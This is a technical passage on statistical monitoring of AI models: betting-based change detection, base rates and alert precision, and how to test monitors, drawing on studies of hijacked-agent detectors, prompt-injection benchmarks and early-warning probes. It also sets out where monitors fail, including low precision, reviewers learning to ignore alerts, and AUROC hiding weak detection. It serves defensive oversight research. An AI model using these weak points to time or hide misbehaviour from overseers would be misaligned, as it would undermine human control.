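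The three models date from 2023 and 2024 and have only 7 to 8 billion parameters. The false-alarm guarantee also applies to newer models, but the detection rates depend on how these checkpoints behaved. Richter and colleagues warn that the test is not designed for isolated changes such as a hidden trigger, which ordinary prompts would rarely activate. The test also needs a reliable behaviour score, which may not exist for behaviours such as deception.

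### One audit or permanent monitoring

The auditing test limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm to 5%, which suits a single decision, such as whether to certify a new version. It is less suitable for a monitor that runs for years. The chances of a first false alarm at each check must add up to no more than that 5%, so they shrink towards zero, and the test becomes slower to detect changes that come late.

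With the payoff e^(z − 0.5), the logarithm of the wealth falls by 0.5 per check on average while nothing has changed, so after 100 normal checks the wealth is typically about e⁻⁵⁰. If the average z then rises by one standard deviation, the logarithm rises by 0.5 per check on average, and the wealth takes about 106 checks to reach 20. A bettor who stakes less loses less before the change but gains more slowly afterwards.

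For permanent monitoring, it makes more sense to limit how often false alarms occur. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, do this with *e-detectors*, which start a new bet at every check. One version, based on the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, adds up the wealth from all the bets:

M = (1 + previous M) × payoff

If nothing has changed, M grows by at most 1 per check on average, so an alert at M = 1/α comes after at least 1/α checks on average. In a single bet, a limit of 20 gives at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Here, the same limit guarantees only that the average number of checks before a false alarm is at least 20. For an average of at least 370 checks, the operator sets the limit at 370. With the payoff e^(z − 0.5) and the z-scores from the CUSUM example, M is 237 at the seventh check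 and 392 at the eighth, which raises an alert.

The closely related CUSUM tracks the logarithm of the best single bet and restarts whenever that bet's value falls below 1. In Polunchenko and Raghavan's simulations of changes in correlated data, the CUSUM performed slightly better than the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure.

### Learning what to monitor

Zhou and colleagues use betting to look for changes that nobody anticipated. At each check, their monitor estimates from the data so far how the stream may have changed, and uses that estimate to build a new function for scoring behaviour. The bet's payoff depends on how far the next item's score exceeds the average score of a *calibration set* of normal items. The scoring function may depend on earlier items in the stream but not on the calibration set.

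One version of the monitor looks for changes in numerical representations of the text or images. Another uses a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to generate yes/no questions. In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The second version generated questions about ambiance and detected the change faster than monitors with fixed scores. One of those fixed monitors measured similarity to texts about ambiance, but it was still slow because the texts poorly predicted how the representations would change.

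The researchers also tested the monitor on a real update to an AI system that drafts doctors' notes at the University of California, San Francisco. They used rheumatology notes from the 60 days before and after the update. All the adaptive monitors detected the change substantially faster than the fixed ones. The yes/no questions were not the fastest method, but the answers showed that doctors needed to restructure drafts or delete unnecessary text less often after the update. Many rheumatologists also reported that the notes had improved, so the alert was correct even though the change was welcome. The test used data from actual clinical use, but it covered only one known update in one department.

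The guarantee is approximate because the calibration set gives only an estimate of the normal average. Zhou and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds as the calibration set grows, and they report good control of false alarms in their tests with as few as 30 items. With 30 scores, the standard error of the average is still 18% of the scores' standard deviation, so an operator who wants very rare false alarms should use more than 30 items.

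Their theory also assumes independent items, which Xie considers unrealistic for deployed language models. Betting can allow for dependence in principle, since the payoff only has to average at most 1 given everything that came before. But the operator then has to know what is normal after each possible history, which a calibration set of separate items does not show.

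## Base rates and the share of alerts that are true

When unwanted behaviour is rare, most alerts can be false even if the false-alarm rate is exactly what the operator intended, because a tiny percentage of the normal runs can outnumber all the bad ones.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

Suppose an AI agent completes a million runs, 100 of which are bad, and an alert with a one-sided z-score threshold of 3 detects 80% of the bad runs. That gives 80 true alerts. If the scores of the 999,900 good runs follow a normal distribution, the alert also fires on 0.135% of them, which gives about 1,350 false alerts. So 80 of the 1,430 alerts are true, a precision of 5.6%.

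Bayes' rule turns this count into a formula:

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the base rate, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The numerator is the share of all runs that are bad and raise an alert. The denominator is the share of all runs that raise an alert.

The false-alarm rate strongly affects precision because it applies to nearly every run. If skewed scores raise the actual rate to 1%, the alert fires on about 10,000 normal runs and its precision falls to 0.8%. The detection rate affects precision much less. Detecting all 100 bad runs instead of 80 would raise it only from 5.6% to 6.9%.

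A run that raises no alert is almost always good, but this is little evidence that the alert works, because an alert that never fired would also be correct for about 99.99% of runs. Of the 998,570 runs that raise no alert, 20 are bad, or about one in 50,000. Among all runs, one in 10,000 is bad, so a run with no alert is only five times less likely to be bad than an average run.

### What a precision of 50% requires

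The operator can raise the threshold to reduce false alerts, but this also loses true ones. Suppose the scores of bad runs follow a normal curve with the same spread as those of normal runs. A detection rate of 80% at a threshold of 3 then means that bad runs have an average z of 3.84. To reach a precision of 50%, the threshold has to rise to about 3.9, where the alert fires on about 48 normal runs and 48 bad ones, and detection falls from 80% to 48%. This result relies on the normal curve far out in its tail, where it is least reliable.

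The formula is easier to use with odds, which are the probability that a run is bad divided by the probability that it is normal:

odds after an alert = odds before × D/F

The ratio D/F is the *likelihood ratio* of an alert. In the example it is 0.8/0.00135, or 593. The odds before the alert are 1 to 9,999, so the odds afterwards are 593 to 9,999, which again gives 5.6%. A precision of 50% means even odds, which would require a likelihood ratio of 9,999.

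Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, applies this relation to the tools that US courts use to predict violent re-arrest before trial. At a base rate of 3%, a "high risk" label is right at least half the time only if the likelihood ratio is at least 32. Published evaluations suggest that current tools have ratios between 2 and 6. Pollanen also proves that rescaling scores without changing their order does not help, because each old threshold has a new equivalent with the same detection and false-alarm rates. Turning z-scores into probabilities therefore cannot make the same alerts more precise.

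Precision can still differ between groups of runs. Suppose 50 of the 100 bad runs occur among 50,000 runs in which the agent can reach outside systems, and the alert has the same error rates in both groups. This group produces 40 true and 67 false alerts, a precision of 37%. The other 950,000 runs produce 40 true and about 1,280 false alerts, a precision of 3%. A team with little time would likely find more bad runs by starting with the first group.

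### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

This problem arose in computer security well before it arose in AI monitoring. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms are the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems, which search a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in. A fuller version appeared in a journal the next year as *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

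Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day leave traces in about ten records each, so the base rate of intrusion records is 2 in 100,000. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of the alarms are true. If the detection rate falls to a more realistic 70%, the share falls to 58%. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are true, even with perfect detection. Counting every ten records as one event, that is 100 false alarms a day alongside two real ones.

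One person could perhaps check 102 alarms a day, but Axelsson believed that with so few of them true, the security officer would learn to ignore them all, including the two that mattered. He found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These seemed to indicate that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He also repeated the old security lore that a burglar should try to get past an alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

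Axelsson assumed the base rate, and he acknowledged that it suits some attacks better than others. An intruder using a stolen account might leave traces in many events, which would make bad events less rare. Similarly, a hijacked AI agent might misbehave in hundreds of runs, and it would then be easier to detect by combining the evidence from all of them than by judging each run alone.

### Precision in tests of AI agents

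A precision measured in one setting does not carry over to another with a different base rate. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) could measure this directly because official calendars show which detections in their financial data are real. Their detector used sudden price moves to find economic announcements. In two sets of candidate times, announcements made up 100% and 82% of the candidates, and the detector's precision was 100% and 91% respectively. In a third set, the base rate was 10.5% and the precision was 18.3%. The formula predicted 17.7% for that set, while averaging the first two precisions would have predicted 95.5%.

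Tests of AI monitors usually contain a far higher share of bad cases than real use does. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of monitors that look for compromised or abnormal agents. In the test sets that contained both normal and bad cases, between 16% and 86% of the cases were bad, and no evaluation varied that share.

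The researchers then tested several detectors on synthetic agent runs, in which an attacker had sometimes planted instructions in the output of a tool. The test set contained 831 hijacked runs and 825 normal ones. Most of the detectors produced a score other than a z-score, but the base-rate calculation is the same because it uses only the two error rates at the chosen threshold. The table shows how three of the detectors would perform if 2% of runs were hijacked.

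| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of tool use and behaviour | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Neural network that reads the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |

AlignmentCheck is a published prompt that asks a language model whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. The table gives its error rates under its own yes/no rule.

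On the test set, about 80% of the first detector's alerts were true. At a base rate of 2%, it would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 runs, with 12 false alerts for every true one. At a base rate of 0.1%, 0.4% of its alerts would be true. An AUROC of 0.879 does not reflect this drop, because AUROC does not depend on the base rate and also gives credit for performance at false-alarm rates that no operator would accept.

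Precision also depends on the kind of normal run. About a quarter of the normal runs were "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from attacks. The first detector raised false alarms on 38.7% of these and on 11.8% of the other normal runs. At the same base rate of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all the normal runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. Abbasi and colleagues therefore want every precision figure reported with both the base rate and the mix of normal cases.

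A better language model does not reliably solve the problem of low precision. On recorded runs from AgentDojo, the implied precision of AlignmentCheck at a 2% base rate was 9.6% with Llama 3.3 70B and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On the synthetic runs, it was only 5.4% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, because AlignmentCheck flagged 31.3% of the normal runs.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tests a monitor that is much closer to a z-score alert. The monitor looks for agents that give up on a task or get it wrong without reporting an error. At each step, it records thousands of numbers from the agent's internal activity and measures how many standard deviations each lies from its mean in successful runs. It combines these distances into one value per step and uses the highest value as the run's score. The full detector adds two similar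 signals, one based on tool errors and one on the text of the run. The threshold is the score that 10% of successful runs exceed.

In a test with simulated airline and shop customers, this detector caught 63% of the failed runs, and 98% of its alerts were true. But 144 of the 165 runs had failed, so an alert on every run would have been right 87% of the time. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that, with the same miss and false-alarm rates, 25% of alerts would be true if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 5% would raise these shares to 38% and 10%. All these figures are rough because the threshold is based on only 21 successful runs.

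*PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports precision assuming a base rate of 8% unethical plans. Its monitors read the early steps of a plan, each of which looks harmless, and predict whether the plan will end in an unethical act. The 8% figure is roughly the share of chatbot requests that are malicious, and the paper describes it as only a stand-in for the rate at which models misbehave.

At that base rate, Gemma 3 27B missed 14% of the unethical plans and had a precision of 35%. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% but missed 31%. None of the seven models in the main comparison met the paper's standard of missing at most 25% with a precision of at least 70%.

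A precision of 100% means that GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms in the test. Even if the test had included 1,000 normal cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be 0.3%. With that rate, precision would be about 95% at a base rate of 8%, but could be as low as 2% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

### When low precision is worth the cost

Alerts with low precision can still be useful. At a precision of 5.6%, reviewers check about 18 alerts for each bad run they find, and that effort may be worthwhile if it stops an agent that is leaking customers' data.

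The costs determine when a review is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that a run is bad, given everything the operator knows about it. Reviewing a normal run wastes C_F, the cost of a false alarm. Ignoring a bad run costs C_M, the harm that a review would have prevented, minus the cost of that review. The expected cost of reviewing is (1 − p)C_F and the expected cost of ignoring the run is pC_M. Reviewing is cheaper when pC_M is greater than (1 − p)C_F, which means

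p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the minimum worthwhile precision is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. By this standard, even the alert with 0.8% precision is well worth having.

The rule applies to each run's own chance of being bad, not to the average across alerts. In the worked example, 5.6% of runs with a z above 3 are bad, but a run with a z of exactly 3 has only a 0.6% chance of being bad. That is still above 0.1%, so the operator should lower the threshold until a run exactly at the threshold has a 0.1% chance. The table gives the total of false alarms and misses at several thresholds, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 1,000.

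| Threshold | Bad runs found, out of 100 | False alerts | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | 22,750 | 0.4% | 26,000 |
| 2.5 | 91 | 6,210 | 1.4% | 15,200 |
| 3 | 80 | 1,350 | 5.6% | 21,400 |
| 3.5 | 63 | 233 | 21% | 36,900 |
| 3.9 | 48 | 48 | 50% | 52,400 |

A threshold of about 2.5 gives the lowest loss, and fewer than one in 60 of its alerts is true. Requiring half of alerts to be true would more than triple the loss. If a miss were only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold would be about 3.7.

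This calculation assumes that reviewers can handle 6,300 alerts and that the last review is as careful as the first. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 525 hours. If Axelsson is right about operators, people who see 60 false alerts for each true one will also start to dismiss the true ones, which will reduce the benefit of the lower threshold. An operator with time for only 300 reviews can review the runs with the 300 highest scores, which in this example include about 63 of the 100 bad runs. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their monitor this way, to rank runs for human review.

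How much a false alarm matters also depends on what follows the alert. If someone spends five minutes reading a log in response, a precision of 5.6% may be excellent. If the alert suspends a customer's account, the same precision means that 17 innocent customers lose access for each guilty one. Pollanen compares precision with the legal standard of "more likely than not" because a wrong label can contribute to someone's detention.

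### Second-stage checks

An operator can also send the alerts through a second, more expensive check before a person sees them. Suppose this check forwards 90% of the bad runs and 5% of the normal ones. It then forwards 72 of the 80 true alerts and about 68 of the 1,350 false ones. Precision rises from 5.6% to 52%, and the two stages together detect 72% of bad runs. Raising the threshold to 3.9 instead gives nearly the same precision but detects only 48% of bad runs.

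The second check's 5% rate has to hold for normal runs that have already raised an alert, which are not typical normal runs. In the study of hijacked agents, hard negatives made up 27% of the normal runs but, going by the reported rates, about 55% of the first detector's false alerts. A second check that does well on randomly chosen normal runs may do much worse on those that have raised an alert. If it lets through half of the false alerts instead of 5%, 675 remain and the precision is only 9.6%. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first stage, it removes no false alerts.

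A second stage also cannot catch the 20 bad runs that the first stage missed, because those runs never reach it. The operator could use both monitors on every run and raise an alert if either one fires, but shared errors limit this approach too. Naagarajan and Streif compared the part of their monitor that reads internal activity with the part that reads text. Of the 144 failed runs, the internal-activity part missed 64 and the text part missed 54. If their misses had been independent, both parts would have missed about 24 of the same runs, but they both missed 36.

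The two stages are less likely to share errors if the second has information that the first lacks. In the same study, a language model that saw only the conversation judged 99% of the runs to be failures. As a second stage, it would have let nearly every alert through. Success depended on the final state of a database, and a successful conversation could end with the same polite words as a failed one. A judge that could inspect the database would cost more per run, but the second stage examines far fewer runs.

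### Correcting a probability for the base rate

Some monitors report a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose a monitor gives a run a 99% probability of being bad, and this figure is well calibrated on a test set where half the runs are bad. In deployment, where one run in 10,000 is bad, a run with the same output has about a 1% probability of being bad.

The correction, which statisticians call *prior correction*, replaces the base-rate odds of the test set with those of real use:

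corrected odds = stated odds × (odds of a bad run in use / odds of a bad run in the test)

A probability of 99% is equivalent to odds of 99 to 1. The odds of a bad run are 1 to 1 in the test and 1 to 9,999 in use, so the corrected odds are 99 to 9,999, a probability of 0.98%. Axelsson uses the same numbers to explain the base-rate fallacy. If a medical test is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it.

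The correction matters for the rule that weighs misses against false alarms, although it does not change which runs look most suspicious. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should review runs with a corrected probability above 0.1%, which corresponds to 91% on the monitor's original scale. An operator who applied the 0.1% limit to the uncorrected probabilities would review almost every run.

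The correction also magnifies small errors in stated probabilities near 100%. A stated probability of 99.9% becomes 9% after correction, while 99% becomes about 1%. Telling the two apart takes thousands of test cases with scores in that range. The correction also assumes that the bad and normal runs in the test resemble those in service. If the test has too few hard negatives, the corrected probability will still be too high.

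### When the base rate is unknown

Operators rarely know how often their models misbehave, but they can still calculate the precision for a range of base rates, as Abbasi and colleagues recommend. This table shows the results for a detection rate of 80%.

| Base rate | Precision with a false-alarm rate of 0.135% | Precision with a false-alarm rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 86% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 7.4% |
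| 1 in 10,000 | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.6% | 0.08% |

A rough estimate of the base rate is sometimes enough to decide whether to review alerts. If the false-alarm rate is 0.135% and a miss is 1,000 times as serious as a false alarm, the average alert is worth reviewing when at least two runs in a million are bad. The operator then only has to judge whether bad runs are at least that common.

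The number of alerts is an unreliable guide to the base rate of bad runs. If normal runs should produce 1,350 alerts and the monitor raises 1,430, the extra 80 could be true alerts, but chance alone changes the total by about 38 in either direction. An actual false-alarm rate of 0.143% instead of 0.135% would also explain all 1,430 alerts without a single bad run. Measuring a false-alarm rate that precisely requires an enormous set of normal runs.

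Reviewers who can recognise bad runs can measure the precision of the alerts directly, without knowing the base rate. To estimate how many bad runs the alert missed, they also need to review a random sample of the runs that raised no alert. The base rate can also change quickly. If an attacker finds a trick that works, bad runs may rise from one in 10,000 to one in 100 within a day, and reviewers used to false alarms may dismiss the alerts even though most are now true.

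### Alerts on whole-model shifts

For an alert on the whole model, the base rate is the share of days or model versions with an unwanted change. This share can be much higher than the share of bad runs. Suppose five of 100 model updates are faulty, and an alert on one metric detects 80% of the faults. With a two-sided threshold of 3, it flags four faulty updates and, on average, 0.26 harmless ones, so its precision is 94% even if the unwanted behaviour is rare among runs.

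The share of alerts that are true also falls when the operator makes many checks. With 200 independent metrics, as in the earlier example, 42% of harmless updates raise at least one alert. About 40 harmless updates then go to review with the five faulty ones, so at most 11% of the flagged updates have a fault. An hourly check of one metric raises about 24 false alarms a year. If the model has two real faults that year and the alert detects both, its precision is 8%.

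The share of alerts that are true also depends on what counts as true. Almost every update changes a model's behaviour slightly, so nearly every alert will be true if any change counts. That doesn't show that the alert is good. The price detector that Huang and colleagues tested had a false-alarm rate of 36%, yet its precision was perfect where every candidate was a real announcement. An operator who cares only about harmful changes has to count alerts on welcome or trivial ones as false alarms, which lowers the base rate.

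There are also far fewer model versions than runs, so a company may have only a handful of past faults to estimate a base rate from. Chauvin and colleagues had no confirmed changes to use for this, and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 hourly checks would have been enough to produce all 37 of their alerts.

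## Testing an alert before it is used

The share of alerts that are true depends on the false-alarm rate and the detection rate, so an operator has to measure both before relying on an alert.

### Separate data for each step

The operator needs three sets of data. The operator uses the first to build the score, for example by estimating means and standard deviations or by training a *probe*, a small model that predicts another model's behaviour from its internal activity. The second is the reference sample of normal units, which is used to set the threshold. The third is the test set, which contains both normal and bad units and is not used in the earlier steps.

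Related units have to stay in the same set. If the operator runs each task ten times and splits the runs between the sets at random, the test set will contain tasks that the score has already been fitted to. Gao found this problem in a published data set on refusals, where 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set. Gao therefore reported separate results for 762 requests that appeared in neither the training data nor the threshold data. The overlap made little difference here, as the main monitor's detection rate fell only from 72% to 71%.

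The operator also has to fix the threshold before looking at the test results. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured the error that results when researchers choose a threshold and estimate its accuracy on the same people. They drew 1,000 random samples of each of several sizes from the questionnaire scores of 44,503 people, 10% of whom had major depression. In each sample, they picked the threshold that best separated people with and without depression. This overstated the detection rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. A threshold fixed in advance gave accurate estimates on average. A sample of 100 contains only about ten people with depression, so a few unusual scores can decide which threshold looks best. Many tests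 of AI monitors have similarly few bad cases.

In a strict procedure for AI agents, Gao fixes the score, the alarm unit and the threshold, records digital fingerprints of the files so that nobody can change them unnoticed, and uses the test set once. Gao keeps crashed runs in the records and does not replace them. If an alert fails such a test and the operator adjusts its threshold, the old test set has become threshold-setting data, so the new threshold needs a test on new data.

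Test results should be counted in alarm units, because each false alarm on a unit requires one review. A test set drawn at random from the same pool as the other data cannot show how the alert performs when conditions change. It is better to build the alert on data from January to June, for example, and test it on data from July, or to test it on customers or tools that the earlier data did not include.

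### How little a small test proves

Suppose an alert with a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.135% raises three alarms on 1,000 normal test runs. The observed rate is 0.3%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.06% to 0.9%. At the lower limit, there would be a 2.5% chance of three or more alarms, and at the upper limit, a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. The result is therefore consistent with the nominal rate and with a rate more than six times as high. Even if the true rate were exactly 0.135%, about 15% of such tests would produce three or more alarms.

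The usual formula for an interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails for counts as low as three alarms in 1,000 runs. It gives −0.04% to 0.64%, and a rate cannot be negative. NIST's *Confidence intervals* describes the Wilson method, whose limits are the two true rates that would put the observed rate exactly 1.96 standard errors away. The Wilson interval here is 0.10% to 0.88%.

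The precision of the estimated false-alarm rate depends mainly on the number of false alarms. The standard deviation of a count of rare events is about the square root of its mean. A 95% margin of error equal to half the mean therefore requires an expected count of about 15, because 1.96 × √15 is about half of 15. At a false-alarm rate of 0.135%, that takes about 11,000 normal runs. A margin of one-tenth of the mean requires about 384 false alarms, or about 285,000 runs.

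| False alarms | Normal runs | Realised rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.06% to 0.87% |
| 15 | 11,000 | 0.14% | 0.08% to 0.22% |
| 135 | 100,000 | 0.135% | 0.11% to 0.16% |

These intervals assume independent runs, so repeated runs of one task count for less.

A sample of 2,218 normal units, the smallest that can guarantee a rate of 0.135%, is also too small for a practical test, because the alert passes only if none of the units raises an alarm. An alert whose true rate is exactly 0.135% has a 5% chance of passing, and one whose true rate is half that has a 22% chance.

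Operators can often collect 11,000 normal runs from past traffic. Reviewers only have to read the 15 or so that raise alarms, to make sure they really are normal. Bad runs are harder to find, so the detection rate is usually less certain. If an alert detects 16 of 20 bad runs, its estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%. If it detects 80 of 100, the interval is 71% to 87%.

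Before the test, the operator has to set a limit on false alarms, called a *false-alarm budget*. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for industrial plants, bases this budget on how often a detector makes a decision and reports the detection rate at that budget instead of AUROC.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random normal one, so it gives equal weight to every pair of bad and normal cases. How many bad cases an alert catches at a 1% false-alarm rate depends on how they compare with the highest-scoring 1% of normal cases, which appear in only 1% of those pairs.

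Three monitors can therefore have the same AUROC and very different detection rates.

| Scores of the bad cases | AUROC | Detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| All above 95% of normal cases but below the top 5% | 0.95 | 0% |
| On a normal curve with the same spread as normal cases | 0.95 | 50% |
| 90% above every normal case, 10% no different from normal cases | 0.95 | 90% |

An operator who saw only the AUROC could not tell the useless monitor from the excellent one.

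### Gao's audit of four monitors

Gao's October 2026 audit shows how large this gap can be with real AI models. Its scores come from probes and from models that read text, so they are not z-scores, but the thresholding problem is the same. The operator has to find a score that few normal units exceed and then see how many bad units exceed it.

Gao compared three monitors in each of four settings. One used only visible information, such as the text of a request, another used the model's internal activity, and the third combined the two. The thresholds were meant to keep the false-alarm rate to no more than 5% or 10%, with 95% confidence. The table shows the results for the combined monitor, with the actual false-alarm rate in brackets.

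| Setting | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Detection at a 5% budget | Detection at a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| LASR | Whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey planted instructions | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20.0%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

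Gao had required a detection rate of at least 80% at both budgets, and no monitor reached it. Reading internal activity still helped on Models Under Pressure. Adding it to the text raised detection at the 5% budget from 38% to 64%, although AUROC rose only from 0.940 to 0.957. AUROC can therefore understate an improvement, and it can also be high when a monitor misses the required detection rate.

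The most striking failure was on AgentDojo, where the agent attempted each task ten times and each alarm applied to a whole task. One monitor, which averaged the model's internal activity over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922. But of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions at least once, it detected none at the 5% budget and four at the 10% budget.

The gap arises partly because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold depends on the highest-scoring safe attempt in each task. A few safe attempts with very high scores barely affect the AUROC, but they can raise the threshold above the scores of almost all unsafe attempts.

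At the 10% budget, the AgentDojo thresholds also produced too many false alarms on new tasks. The three main monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0%, or 14 to 15 of the 75 tasks with a safe attempt. Gao calculates that the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been just 0.17% if the tasks used to set the threshold had come from the same distribution as the test tasks. The two sets contained different user tasks, so a test on new tasks can reveal this kind of problem. Alarms can also be concentrated in one part of a test set without this showing in the overall rate. At the 5% budget, the text-based monitor's only two false alarms were both in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, where its false-alarm rate was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall.

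Gao decided beforehand that the AgentDojo test needed at least 40 tasks with an unsafe attempt. It had 38, so Gao labels the test as having too few positive cases. For the monitor that detected none of them, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 0% to about 9%. Even if the test had included two more cases and the monitor had detected both, it would have detected only 2 of 40. A more serious limitation is that the result applies to ten attempts per task. When Gao recalculated the thresholds and results with one attempt per task, the combined monitor's detection rate at the 10% budget ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on which of the ten attempts was used.

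On ST-WebAgentBench, Gao had only 23 independent normal units for setting the threshold, and even a 10% false-alarm budget requires 29. The monitor that read internal activity had an AUROC of 0.874, but no threshold could meet either of Gao's budgets with 95% confidence, so the procedure did not set one. A monitor without a threshold raises no alarms, and a careless writer could report this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

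Gao also trained a probe specifically to perform well at false-alarm rates below 10%. On the refusal data, this lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection at the 10% budget from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A similar probe aimed at the 5% budget detected 57%, compared with 72% for the original. Gao had seen the test results before trying this, so the experiment shows that AUROC and detection can move in opposite directions but is not evidence for the training method.

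The four settings are case studies, and Gao does not use them to estimate how often such monitors fail. Both agent tests used one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Whether the alert comes in time

A monitor can detect nearly every failure and still raise the alert too late to prevent harm. If an AI agent emails a customer's data to a stranger, an alert raised after the email is sent helps with the clean-up but does not prevent the leak. A test should therefore record when each alert fires as well as whether it fires.

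*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) presents PREWARN, a procedure for testing alerts on any failure with an identifiable starting point, or *onset*. The tester chooses a false-alarm budget, uses one set of data to find the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms on normal responses within that budget, and runs the monitor with that threshold on a separate test set. An alarm counts as early if it comes before the onset and late if it comes after.

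The researchers applied the procedure to responses that get stuck in a repeating loop until they reach the length limit. They used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and collected ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and people checked its labels in the test sets. The monitors were again probes rather than z-scores. They scored every token and raised an alarm on a response as soon as one token's score reached the threshold.

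The table shows results for probes that read each model's ordinary internal activity, with a budget of 5%. Random alarms with the same budget show how often an alarm would come before the onset by chance.

| Model | AUROC | First alarm before the onset | Random alarms before the onset | Median time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
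| Mistral 7B | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The percentages cover only the looping responses that raised an alarm. With the probes, nearly all looping responses did. On Mistral, the probe detected looping well but usually gave poor early warning. Its AUROC there was almost as high as on the other two models, so AUROC alone would not have shown the difference in early warning.

AUROC was just as poor a guide to choosing a probe. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and a probe can read any of them. De Negri and colleagues measured each layer's *warning coverage*, the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that the probe flagged. On Apertus, warning coverage was seven times as high at the best layer as at the worst, even though AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer. They also tested a rule that flags only the final token of a response that has reached the length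 limit. It had an AUROC of 0.999 on Apertus, although it could never give a warning.

Warning coverage can be misleading, because a monitor that flags most of every long response also flags the tokens before a loop. When the researchers trained extra components inside each model along with the probe, warning coverage more than doubled on all three models. But many of the added flags came long before the loop began, and the share of responses with an early first alarm barely rose. On Llama, these flags may partly reflect the length of the response so far, because loops usually began after a normal response would have ended.

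The thresholds carried over well to new prompts from the same sources, where the probes had false-alarm rates of 4.5% to 5.6%. On two sources that the researchers had kept out of training and threshold-setting, the rates fell below 1%, but warnings also became rarer. For the probes in the table, the share of first alarms that came before the onset fell to 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. The onset of repetition is also unusually easy to locate. For a gradual failure, such as an agent slowly losing track of its instructions, people may disagree about the onset by more than the length of the warning.

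### Deliberately introduced changes

Real failures are often too rare to fill a test set, so testers introduce changes of known size and count how many the alert detects. For the chatbot's refusal alert, the operator could take a day's 10,000 answers and replace 150 that were not refusals with refusals, which raises the rate by 1.5 percentage points. With a daily standard deviation of 0.5 points and a threshold of 3, the alert should fire on half of such days, compared with 16% after a rise of 1 point and 84% after a rise of 2 points. If repeated tests give much lower figures, the baseline or the calculation is wrong.

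Replacing some of the chatbot's answers with refusals tests the threshold but not the grader, because the operator chooses refusals that the grader will recognise. Changing the chatbot's instructions so that it refuses more often tests both, but gives the operator less control over the size of the change.

Testing an alert on a graded series of changes, like the one in the TinyChange benchmark of Chauvin and colleagues, is more informative than testing it on a single large change, because it shows how small a change can be before detection begins to fail.

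The changes should also be of different kinds. *How to spot outliers* (2026) tests a monitor on financial risk data that contained no confirmed failures. It adds eight kinds of error, including sudden jumps, values that stop updating, reversed signs and slow drift. All the errors come after the period used to build the monitor, so they cannot contaminate the baseline, and the monitor never receives the labels that mark them.

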